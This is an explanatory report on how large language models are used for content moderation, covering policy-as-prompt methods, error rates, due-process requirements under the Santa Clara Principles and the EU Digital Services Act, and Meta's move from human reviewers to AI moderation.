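# Can language models moderate content with consistency, transparency and appeal rights?

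## How does a language model decide whether a post breaks the rules?

Content moderation is the work of deciding whether a user's post or account breaks a service's rules, and acting on that decision. Any site that publishes what its users write does some of it, whether through one volunteer on a hobby forum or through the thousands of reviewers who work for Facebook and TikTok. Software has helped for a long time, first with lists of banned words and later with statistical models. In the past few years platforms have started to give part of the judging to large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to continue a piece of writing and that can, as a result, follow instructions in ordinary prose. Given a platform's written policy and a post, such a model can produce a verdict and an explanation. (A chatbot that refuses a request is a different matter, since it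 limits its own output and passes no judgment on what somebody else has posted.)

### From report to appeal

A post enters moderation when another user reports it or software flags it. A person or a program then decides whether it breaks a rule. If it does, the platform removes the post, covers it with a warning, shows it to fewer people or suspends the account. The platform tells the author what happened and why, and the author can appeal, which means asking for a second decision.

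Software now does a larger share of this work than it once did. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company at first relied on users' reports, which its staff reviewed one by one, but by 2020 its software could find many kinds of violation without a report. Much of that software consists of classifiers, an older kind of moderation model that engineers train on labelled examples to score any new post for one fixed category, such as nudity. A platform can act automatically on posts with the highest scores and send those with middling scores to human reviewers. *How review teams work*, last updated in 2024 by Facebook's parent company, Meta, describes roughly this division: software removes a large amount of violating content, often before anyone sees it, and thousands of reviewers handle what the software misses or cannot settle. Meta also lets its software decide whether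 to act on a user's report, without human review, when it can analyse the reported post.

Bluesky, a smaller network, divides moderation by subject. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that software from the company Hive applies labels such as "porn" and "self-harm" there, while human moderators assign "rude", "intolerance" and "threat". *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the large platforms, classifiers screen posts first, and people mostly handle edge cases, appeals and the labelling of training data. A language model can review doubtful posts after a classifier, label training examples, draft the notice, or do the first review of an appeal.

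### Two ways to automate a policy

In the older method, policy staff write guidelines, people use them to label posts, and engineers train a classifier on the labels. OpenAI points out in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that this kind of classifier is never given the policy itself. It infers the rules from similarities among posts that people gave the same label.

Good labels are slow to collect. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta collects them. Policy makers first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Training expert reviewers takes a couple of months, and the reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week. Expanding from the first few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months and multiplies the labelling cost by at least ten. When the policy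 changes, some of those labels become wrong.

The newer method puts the policy itself into the prompt, the text that a language model receives as input. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, gave it its name. The prompt has three parts: an instruction, the policy, and the content to judge. The model continues this text a fragment at a time, computing at each step how probable each possible next fragment is. If the instruction asks for reasoning, the model writes the reasoning first, and the reasoning then becomes part of the text from which it computes the label. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, with *q* for the whole prompt, the system flags a post when

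P(violation | *q*) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the platform chooses.

Putting a new rule in a prompt is faster because nobody has to label thousands of posts before the rule takes effect. In a large set of labelled examples, one annotator's misreading has little effect because the other labels outweigh it, but with a prompt, as Palla and colleagues observe, the text alone has to convey the rule's whole intent, and nobody can look inside the model to check that it does. Staff still need human labels to test the prompt, though far fewer. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta describes comparing a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment.

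Liu and colleagues both put the policy in the prompt and train the model on labelled cases. A few hundred cases often worked as well as tens of thousands under ordinary training. A prompt can also contain precedents instead of detailed rules. Majumdar and colleagues tried both approaches on Bluesky posts and found almost no difference in accuracy for the best model, though the precedents made one model run about 6.5 times slower. *Case as Judge* (2026) goes further in using precedents, with a library of past cases that vote on each new post. Staff change the policy by editing the library.

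### One borderline post

Suppose a small social network has a rule about slurs, and a user reports a post that contains one. Everything here is invented. The network's software assembles the following prompt, with the slur spelled out as the author wrote it:

> **Instruction.** Decide whether the post breaks the rule. Reason step by step. Then give one label, VIOLATES or ALLOWED, and the number of the sentence in the rule that decided it.
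>
> **Rule.** (1) Do not post slurs for people of a particular race, religion, disability or other protected characteristic. (2) Quoting a slur to report or condemn its use does not break this rule.
>
> **Post.** A man on the bus called my sister a [slur] today and everyone looked at their shoes. Nobody should have to hear that word on the way to work.

A competent model might reason that the post contains a slur for an ethnic group, but that the writer attributes the word to a stranger and objects to it in the last sentence, so sentence 2 applies. It then outputs the label ALLOWED and the number 2. Ordinary software matches the label to an action, in this case leaving the post up and closing the report. If the label had been VIOLATES, the software would have removed the post and sent its author a notice citing sentence 1.

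A list of banned words would have flagged this post every time. A classifier might or might not have flagged it, depending on how many quoted slurs its training examples included. The main attraction of using a language model is that it can read the exception in the rule, but somebody has to have written that exception. Without sentence 2, the most literal reading of the rule would require removing the post.

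Policy writers can also handle such a case in the label itself. *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) explains how to write policies for a model, based on the pair's experience running safety teams at OpenAI and Facebook. Its sample hate-speech policy has a category called "Contextualized Hate Text" for passages that contain hateful language while explaining a situation that is not hateful as a whole. The bus post would probably fall into this category, the least severe of the three for hate, and the platform would then have to decide separately whether to remove posts in it. The paper also advises putting exclusions before inclusions and ordering categories carefully, because a model tends to sort a post into the first category that fits.

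Without the post's last sentence, a model would have to infer the writer's disapproval, and the evidence may be outside the post, in the thread or in what the author usually writes. Whoever designs the prompt decides what evidence the model can consider. Majumdar and colleagues gave their models each post alone and name this as a limitation, particularly for rudeness in replies. Liu and colleagues' sample prompt includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts.

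### Two kinds of error

If the network takes down the bus post, which did not break the rules, it has made a wrongful removal. If it leaves up a post that uses the slur as an insult, it has missed a violation. Wrongful removals lower precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct. Missed violations lower recall, the share of all violating content that the system caught.

Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 random posts from Bluesky, judged each by hand under Bluesky's policy, and found that about 27 broke the rules. They then compared Bluesky's own moderation with language models given the policy in the prompt. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's percentages.

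| System | Violations caught | Violations missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own service | 3 | 24 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 18 | 9 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 | 16 | 11 | 35 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

Gemini wrongly flagged only about 1.5% of the innocent posts, but nearly half of its flags were wrong. When violations are rare, innocent posts outnumber them so heavily that even a small error rate produces many wrong flags. The same team collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months of 2025. At that rate, the model would wrongly flag roughly 17 million posts, and a platform that removed everything it flagged would wrongly remove all of them.

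The table's figures are uncertain because the sample contains only 27 violations. A single post moves recall by almost four points, and Bluesky's perfect precision rests on about three posts. On a separate set of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, the annotators, who were the researchers themselves and not professional moderators, agreed that 83.7% were violations. Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is high only when both are high. Gemini's F1 score was much higher than Bluesky's, at 0.60 compared with 0.22. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and a platform that cares more about wrongful removals than about missed rudeness has no reason to weight them equally.

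With a classifier, the platform can act on such a preference by moving the threshold. Raising it makes removals fewer and more likely to be correct, but misses more violations. This is harder with language models that reason first. Liu and colleagues found that the reasoning usually reveals the answer before the model reaches the label, so the label's probability is close to 0 or 1 and moving the threshold has little effect. On one task, the model caught 5% of violations at a threshold strict enough for 90% precision. When the team had it make a first decision, answer some narrower questions about the evidence, and decide again, it caught 59% at the same precision.

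### Why the answer can change

A language model can label the same post differently under the same rule, partly because of sampling. It usually picks each next fragment of text partly at random, in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. An early difference in wording can lead the model's reasoning to a different conclusion. When Liu and colleagues ran a model six times on each training example, at three temperatures, its answers to some examples differed. Majumdar and colleagues set the temperature to zero to suppress this variation. Averaging over several runs also helps, but each extra run costs money.

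A policy's wording also affects the model's decisions, even when the meaning stays the same. Palla and colleagues got different accuracy from the same policy by changing its style and layout. Changes to the policy's substance matter more. In the Bluesky experiment, adding detailed rules and exceptions to bare label definitions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged.

A platform's decisions may also change when it switches models or its supplier updates one, even if its rules stay the same. In the table, two models applied the same policy to the same posts, and one wrongly flagged more than twice as many as the other. Changing the settings of a single model can also change its decisions. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact model that accepts a custom policy and can work with or without written reasoning. Turning the reasoning on raised its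 F1 score from 0.72 to 0.83 in a test scenario about a game but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 in one about film. Neumann and colleagues add that the platform's prompt is often not the only one, because the company that built the model may have placed its own instructions above it.

Putting the policy in the prompt makes enforcement easy to change deliberately, because a new rule doesn't require the new labels and retraining that a classifier would need. An employee can delete sentence 2 of the slur rule in the evening, and by morning the network is removing posts that it would have left up the day before. The number of posts affected varies by revision; in the 50,000-post test set behind *Case as Judge*, a policy change gave 10,000 posts a different label. Fast changes help when a new form of abuse appears, but they also mean that enforcement can shift while the public rules stay the same,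 since the prompt and the published policy are separate documents. Palla and colleagues suggest keeping a "prompt genealogy", a log of every edit and the reason for it.

### A model built to take a policy

Most of the models above are general-purpose, but in October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which it built for content moderation. It comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), and anyone may download it, modify it and use it commercially. It takes a policy and a piece of text, and returns a conclusion and its reasoning. The user supplies the policy and decides what to do with the result. OpenAI gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site looking for fake reviews.

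A policy can be as short as one sentence, like the rule against requests for passwords or secret keys in *Safety and security*, UC San Diego's guide for its software developers. Policies can also be ready-made. OpenAI published a set of safety rules written as prompts alongside *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Other models work on the same principle, including the much smaller one that Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) present in *CoPE*.

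The models did moderately well in testing. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models had to apply several policies at once and scored a point only if they got every one right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's much bigger gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. Because a single wrong answer loses the point, a model's accuracy on each policy can be higher than its score. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the safeguard models.

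Unlike a classifier, the model gives a verdict without a calibrated probability, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, so a platform has no score on which to set a threshold. The model's reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. OpenAI's model card *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* describes the raw reasoning as meant for developers and safety staff, not the general public. A platform that wants to tell users why it removed their posts would need to write a separate explanation.

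Reasoning through a policy takes more time and computing power than scoring a post, and OpenAI does not recommend using the model to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI's own products use small, fast classifiers to pick out content that might matter in areas such as self-harm, and send only that content to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all the computing power in some of the company's recent launches.

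## What does due process require of a content moderator?

Suppose the small network wrongly takes down the post about the man on the bus and tells its author only, "This post violated our guidelines." The author cannot tell which guideline the network applied, whether a person or a program judged the post, or whether anybody will review the decision. Due process is the legal term for the protections that would help here, chiefly known rules, notice, reasons, an impartial decision and an appeal. Courts and government agencies have long owed these to the people they judge. Civil society groups, legislators and judges have given different answers to the newer question of whether a private company owes them to its users.

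### The Santa Clara Principles

In 2018 a coalition of human rights organisations, advocates and academics published the original Santa Clara Principles, a short voluntary code for platforms. The code asked companies to publish the numbers of posts they remove and accounts they suspend, tell each affected user why, and offer an appeal. Twelve large companies endorsed it, including Apple, Google, Reddit and Facebook, but very few followed through, according to the coalition's own *Toolkit for Social Media Companies*.

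The coalition published a longer version in 2021. Under it, a notice should identify the post, cite the specific clause it broke, explain how the company found the post and tell the user how to appeal. Suspended users should still be able to read the notice. A person or panel with no part in the first decision should review the appeal. The reviewers should know the post's language and cultural context, consider any new information from the user, and explain the result. The company should also publish how many appeals succeed, with a separate count for posts that software first flagged, and how accurate the software is in different languages and categories.

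Under the revised code, a company should let software remove posts or suspend accounts only when it has high confidence in the software's accuracy, whether or not people also review the decisions. Users should know when software made or assisted a decision and should understand its logic in broad terms. These general principles apply to every company. The detailed principles on numbers, notice and appeal are for the largest and most mature companies, but smaller ones should plan for them as they grow. The code is not meant as a template for regulation, and it has no enforcement mechanism.

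### The Digital Services Act, article by article

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, turned many of the same ideas into legal duties. In *Fair Moderation Process*, a chapter of a book on the Act, Husovec (2024) describes it as "due process regulation for companies". A service's duties depend on its role and size. Every intermediary, including internet access providers, has some. Hosting services, which store users' material, have additional duties, and online platforms, which also distribute that material to the public, have further ones.

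Article 14 applies to all of them. The version that the Council of the European Union published in 2022 requires providers to describe in their terms and conditions, in plain language, any restrictions on what users may post and the tools used in moderation, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. Providers must tell users about significant changes to the terms and enforce them in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. A network that moderates by prompt could arguably describe its tools without publishing the prompt, and the duty to announce changes covers only the terms. If an employee deleted an exception from the prompt but not from the public rules, the network might not have to tell users, although enforcing a rule that differs from the published one would be hard to call diligent or objective.

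Article 17 applies to every hosting service. When a host removes or demotes a post, cuts off payments or suspends an account because of what the user posted, it must send the user a statement of reasons no later than when the restriction begins. The statement must give the type of restriction, the facts the host relied on, the rule or law applied and why it covers the post, any use of automation, and the user's options for redress. For the bus post, an adequate statement might read: "We removed your post because it contains an ethnic slur, which sentence 1 of our slur rule prohibits. Another user reported it, and a language model made the decision. You can challenge the decision in court."

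The person who wrote the bus post could act on that statement, because it shows that the model overlooked sentence 2. Husovec notes that software may write such statements. But the article requires the facts "relied on in taking the decision", which is a demanding standard for a language model because its explanation can cite the right clause and sound sensible without reporting what produced the verdict.

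Article 17 does not require a host to give a statement of reasons for deceptive commercial spam, or to a user whose contact details it does not have. It is less clear whether the article covers labels. Husovec argues that labelling a post does not by itself restrict its visibility, though blurring the labelled image would, and most companies seem to agree. If a host changes its ranking system without targeting specific posts, such as by demoting violent content in general, it only has to disclose the change publicly.

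Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Both the author of a removed post and a person whose report the platform rejected can complain. The platform must handle complaints in a timely, non-discriminatory and non-arbitrary way, and reverse its decision when a complaint shows it was wrong. Suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not leave them to software alone.

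That last requirement covers only complaints, so a model may make the first decision alone. For complaints, the wording seems to let a model read the file, propose an outcome and draft the reply if qualified staff supervise it. The article does not specify how long the supervisor must spend on each case. Husovec reads it to mean that the user should at least get a proper response to the objections raised. The Santa Clara Principles go further by calling for review by a person who had no part in the original decision.

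The complaint system also has to be easy to reach. Before the European Commission intervened, Facebook and Instagram users needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the related tool for reporting illegal content. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promise to cut this to two clicks legally binding, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

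Article 21 lets users take a dispute outside the company, to any dispute settlement body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the user pays nothing or a nominal fee. Its decision does not bind the platform, but if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. Husovec calls the result a system of second opinions that platforms cannot easily ignore. Such a system is needed because a company that writes the rules and has a stake in the outcome of disputes cannot interpret those rules impartially. Users also keep their right to go to court.

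The wording of these articles may still change. In a November 2025 report, the European Commission stressed that it did not intend to reopen the Act. But on 4 December 2026 it invited evidence for an evaluation of how the law is working, including its rules on complaints and out-of-court disputes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

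### What small services escape

The Digital Services Act exempts small platforms from its appeal duties, but they must still publish their rules and explain their decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of the Digital Services Act ensuring safer online spaces* (2026) oversimplifies this by describing the Act as applying to most platforms "except micro and small enterprises". EU law counts a business as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

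| Duty | Micro or small platform | Medium or larger platform |
|---|---|---|
| Clear terms, applied with care (Article 14) | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly transparency report (Article 15) | No | Yes |
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Yes | Yes |
| Internal complaints, not decided by software alone (Article 20) | No | Yes |
| Out-of-court dispute settlement (Article 21) | No | Yes |

A platform that outgrows the size limits keeps its exemption from Articles 20 and 21 for another twelve months. A platform that the Commission has designated as very large, generally one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, gets no exemption, however few people it employs. Articles 20 and 21 do not apply to hosting services of any size that do not distribute content to the public, such as private file storage.

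So the small network with the slur rule would owe the author of the bus post a specific and truthful explanation, but it would not have to review its decision. If it chose to offer appeals, it could let a model handle all of them, because the bar on purely automated decisions is in Article 20, which does not apply to it.

### The United States

American law starts from the platform's own freedom of speech. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could moderate and required them to explain each decision to the affected users. NetChoice, a trade association that includes several of those platforms, challenged both laws. One federal appeals court found that Florida's explanation requirement was probably unconstitutional, because the burden of explaining millions of removals would discourage platforms from moderating at all. Another upheld the explanation requirement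 in the Texas law, which also required an appeal process.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both judgments and sent the cases back because neither court had properly considered the full range of services and functions that the laws might cover. The majority said that a platform engages in protected expression when it chooses which posts to include in a feed such as Facebook's, and that a state may not interfere merely to achieve a better balance of opinion. It told the lower courts to ask, for each kind of service, whether requiring individual explanations unduly burdens the platform's own expression. A state may therefore be able to require some explanations from some services, but the Court did not decide how many or how detailed they could be.

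In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether any human being makes an expressive choice that the Constitution protects when a platform's owners tell a language model to remove "hateful" content and the model decides what is hateful. On that reasoning, a company that writes a detailed policy into its prompt would have a stronger claim to protection than one that leaves the judgment to the model. For now, users in the United States mostly depend on the procedures that companies choose to offer.

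### Individual rights or better systems?

Articles 17, 20 and 21 treat moderation somewhat like a court case, giving each person a decision, reasons and an appeal. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that this is misleading. The choices that matter most come before any individual decision, when a company designs its ranking system, sets the threshold at which software removes a post, or decides how many reviewers to hire for a language. Appeals correct errors one at a time, and only for people who appeal, who may not be typical. Douek wants regulators to look at the whole system instead, for example by requiring companies to publish moderation plans and to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or lobbying.

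Suppose a platform removes 10 million posts a month and 95% of the removals are correct, which leaves 500,000 wrongful removals. If 2% of the people wrongly affected appeal and all of them win, the platform restores 10,000 posts and 490,000 stay down. Raising precision by one percentage point would prevent 100,000 of the errors, including many that nobody would have appealed.

Defenders of individual rights can accept all of this arithmetic. A shopkeeper who wrongly loses the account that customers order through needs it back, and better precision next month won't restore it. Husovec adds that people need legal certainty because they build their lives and livelihoods on these services, and a company that can quietly bend its rules can ruin them without warning. He also sees individual disputes as a way to improve the system, because a platform that has to pay whenever it loses before an outside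 body has a reason to make fewer mistakes and explain its decisions better.

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems and that the platforms reversed around 30% of them. Appeals therefore gave users a remedy in nearly 50 million cases. The 30% is not an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people choose which decisions to contest, and it excludes mistakes that nobody challenged.

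The two approaches are compatible, and the Act combines them by also requiring the largest platforms to assess and improve their systems. It is harder to decide how much procedure each decision deserves. Husovec agrees with Douek, to a limited extent, that this should depend on what is at stake, so closing an account would require a full dispute process, but labelling a sensitive image would require much less. The Santa Clara Principles likewise prioritise appeals against removals and suspensions.

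Cost has been one of the main objections to individual explanations, but a language model can write one for every post for very little money. These explanations are useful only if they are true. Using a model also means that a single error affects more posts. If the network's prompt lacks the exception for quoted slurs, the model will probably remove hundreds of posts like the one about the bus. One successful appeal could lead the network to correct the prompt and recheck every post removed under it, whereas restoring only the appealed post would leave the prompt uncorrected and the other posts down.

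### Rules by the millions

Both camps assume that somebody can check a decision against rules. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) questions whether that remains true when a language model enforces them. The paper starts from the distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, sets in advance what is allowed. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves most of the judgment to whoever applies it. Rules make decisions easier to predict and check, but standards adapt better to unusual cases.

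Facebook's written policy on hate speech has become much more like a set of rules. It grew from about 50 words in 2011 to about 1,600 by the end of 2024, with definitions, examples and exceptions, before Meta cut it to roughly 1,300 in 2025. Enforcement by language model is less rule-like, because the model weighs context as a person applying a standard would. But Keydar and colleagues think the model is doing something new, which they call "rules by the millions". In training, it has absorbed a vast number of tiny patterns about words, speakers and situations, and it uses all of them at once to reach a verdict, with weights that nobody can read. Users can therefore study the published policy closely and still not know what the model will do with their posts.

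In one test, Google's Gemini was given a one-sentence definition of hate speech and a sentence repeating an antisemitic claim about Jewish ownership of the American media. Gemini classified the sentence as hate speech. When the same claim was attributed to the *New York Times*, the answer changed to "not hate speech", and when it was attributed to the political strategist Steve Bannon, the answer changed back. A person might draw the same distinctions. But the definition contained nothing about attribution, so the model had supplied that part of the policy itself, and an outside observer can't tell which of its learned patterns determined the answer.

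The experiment was small, using a single claim in three versions. Its definition was also far shorter than a real policy, and a longer one might have settled how to treat a claim that the writer attributes to somebody else. Human moderators, too, rely on unwritten understanding that users cannot read in advance. In one way a model is easier to know than a person, because anyone with access can run thousands of test posts through it before it moderates a real one. A platform could even let users check their drafts, although this would help people trying to get abuse past the filter as much as people trying to follow the rules.

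The argument does show that publishing a policy is no longer enough to make the rules known, and that someone must also test how the model applies it. Keydar and colleagues recommend regular mandatory audits with public results, and point out that existing oversight tends to focus on the wording of policies. In an early case before Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created to review its decisions, Facebook argued that it did not matter whether software or a person had removed the post.

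### Legitimacy and the people who do the work

*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports that 33 people who work on or study moderation agreed that good moderation is principled, consistent, contextual, proactive, transparent and accountable, and that companies mostly fall short. The participants included current and former staff of Meta, Twitter and Google, academics, and volunteer moderators. They took part in six online design workshops on what successful moderation would look like and what stands in its way.

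Several of them stressed process legitimacy, meaning that users accept a decision because they consider the procedure fair, even when they dislike the result. A product manager at Meta said that people need not agree with every decision but "have to respect the process by which we made them". An academic who also moderates warned that users will undermine even a very effective system if they do not believe its outcomes are fair. A designer at a game company said that better detection often fails to convince users that decisions have improved, so a platform has to work on both detection and users' confidence in the decisions. This fits research on procedural justice, which suggests that people are more willing to follow rules when they see the authority behind them as legitimate.

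Casey Fiesler, of the University of Colorado Boulder, described how the appeals process can fail on TikTok. Other creators had told Fiesler that the appeal form no longer asked why they were appealing. Users pressed a button and eventually learned whether their post was back, but not what rule it had supposedly broken, so they could not avoid repeating the violation.

The workshops took place in June and July 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so the participants were not judging current language models. Most were Western, white and highly educated, and Blackwell recruited many through existing contacts. No outsourced reviewers took part, although they make most of the human decisions. The participants were also professionals describing what they believe about users, which is weaker evidence than asking users themselves. Legitimacy in this sense depends on perception, and a fluent, courteous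 explanation from a language model could make a bad process look fair, so user satisfaction doesn't prove that a platform's procedures work.

The participants also rejected the idea that a platform can be neutral about values. Anyone who writes a rule against hate speech takes a side on what counts as hateful. Users can still expect the moderator to apply the chosen rule without favour.

### Six tests

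The code, the Act and the practitioners differ in how much they require, but their requirements overlap enough to yield six tests. The tests apply equally to a language model, a team of people or both working together.

1. **Known rules.** Can users find out before they post what the moderator will actually enforce, and do they hear about changes? Article 14 requires published terms. With a language model, the platform also has to show that the prompt and the model's behaviour match them.
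2. **Like cases treated alike.** Does the moderator give the same answer to posts that differ only in ways that the rules treat as irrelevant? A slur aimed at someone and a slur quoted in order to condemn it are different cases under the network's rule. The same quotation in two dialects is not.
3. **An impartial decider.** Does the moderator apply the rules without leaning towards a political side, a social group or the company's own interests? The platform may choose its values, but it has to apply them evenly to everyone.
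4. **True reasons.** Does the explanation report what really produced the decision? Article 17 asks for the facts on which the host relied, and a plausible justification composed afterwards does not meet that description.
5. **An effective appeal.** Can the user raise an objection, have somebody capable of changing the outcome consider it, and get the post or account back in time for it to matter? The Act requires qualified supervision, and the Santa Clara Principles a fresh human reviewer.
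6. **Outside scrutiny.** Can people who do not work for the platform check the other five? Users see only their own cases, so this takes published figures, access for researchers, and independent bodies that can examine both single decisions and the system that made them.

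## How much moderation do language models do now, and do they make fewer mistakes than people?

The six tests concern procedure, but companies defend the switch to language models mostly by citing accuracy. Meta, which has said the most about this, claims that the models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers. By June 2026, they were reportedly doing about half of the review work at Meta that people would otherwise have done. Meta's claim is plausible for scams and fake accounts, where it has published its most specific results. There is much less public evidence for satire, political speech or slurs quoted to condemn them, and some Meta employees say that the models miss nuance and remove legitimate posts.

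### Meta's rollout

Meta began making this argument in 2025, when it wrote that it was starting to see language models outperform people "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. That December, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* described a test in which the newest models beat both the company's existing software and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities, a common scam tactic.

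In March 2026, Meta announced its full plan in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026). Over the next few years, it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI systems and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta had built the new tools on large language models and that Accenture was one of the firms that had supplied its moderators. Employees would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

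Meta also reported that in early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. They stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no review team had caught. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%, and views of ads containing scams and other serious violations fell by 7%. Only the solicitation result compares the mistakes of models and people. Most of the others concern fraud, which is usually a question of fact. Whether a shop using a sporting-goods chain's logo at a suspicious web address is fake, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Meta's policies.

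In June the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta wanted them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Half of the review requests is less than half of all moderation, since older software already acts on many posts without asking a person. The 90% target applies to tasks rather than staff, and only for some content, so it is narrower than the headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) suggests. It is unclear when Meta reached the 50% level, though The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places it in 2025.

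The newspaper's sources said Meta mainly wanted to save billions of dollars and invest the money in AI. Meta denied this and said its reason was quality. In its tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Some employees already thought the rollout was too fast. They said the models were removing or hiding harmless posts and that Meta had too few ways to measure the models' performance. Meta also rejected this.

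In November employees repeated these complaints to the Guardian in more detail. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24, 2026) relays their description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their members. They said the software struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and quickly removed legitimate posts, and that the people affected had few ways to appeal. One told the newspaper that even users who know somebody at Meta now find it very hard to reach a person who can help, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Meta replied that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules and can appeal, and repeated the figures of 13% and 10%.

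The employees were anonymous, worked for a company that was cutting their colleagues' jobs, and gave no error rates. The only figures in the coverage come from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But a monitoring group hears of more cases as it becomes better known, and the count doesn't show whether a language model, an older classifier or a person made each decision.

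The employees and the company could both be right, because a system can be much better than people at recognising fake shops but worse at recognising irony, and still make fewer mistakes on average.

### What the 13% leaves out

Meta does not define "mistake" in its statement. The word could mean only a wrongful removal, or it could also include missed violations and posts removed under the wrong rule. If it means only wrongful removals, and human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, then models that made 13% fewer mistakes and found 10% more violations would remove 87 posts wrongly and 990 correctly. Precision would rise from 90% to about 92%, so about one removal in twelve would still be wrong. That is a real improvement, but smaller than many readers might expect from the headline figure.

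The average can also improve while one category gets worse. In the invented example below, people make 100 mistakes in each of two equally large categories. The models make far fewer mistakes on solicitation and a third more on political speech, and the total still falls by 13%.

| Category | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual solicitation | 100 | 40 | −60% |
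| Political speech | 100 | 134 | +34% |
| Both | 200 | 174 | −13% |

Nothing published shows that Meta's results look like this. A breakdown by policy area or language would show whether they do. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but a system can cover a language and still judge posts in it badly.

Meta also hasn't said which posts were in the test. Nearly all cases in a random sample of posts are easy, while most disputed removals are hard, so the same model could look excellent on one sample and mediocre on the other. Nor has Meta said whether "humans" means its contractors or its own specialists. It gave the same two percentages in June and in November, when it called them the results of its latest tests, although it was changing models between those dates. According to heise, Meta had been using Google's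 Gemini and had told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. Models differ in how they apply the same policy, so it matters which of the two produced the 13%.

Meta deploys a system only after it has consistently outperformed current methods, which is easier in areas where those methods are poor. In its tests, Meta treats the verdicts of its most experienced reviewers as the correct answers, so the tests cannot reveal those reviewers' own mistakes.

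Training on human decisions has similar limits. Meta trained the models partly on decisions that human reviewers made in appeals, heise reports. A model can become more accurate than the individual reviewers it learned from, because one reviewer's mistake has little influence among thousands of other decisions. But if most reviewers misread a dialect in the same way, the model will probably learn to misread it too.

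Appeals of the models' own decisions would provide a partial check on the test, because Meta would not have chosen the cases. They would not give an error rate. Meta has not published, alongside the 13%, how many of the models' decisions users appealed and how many it reversed.

### What other platforms have disclosed

TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and says over 97% of those removals used automated detection (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). That percentage doesn't show how much language models do, because automated detection also includes classifiers and software that recognises copies of known videos. In its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025), TikTok said only that it was piloting language models to improve accuracy and speed.

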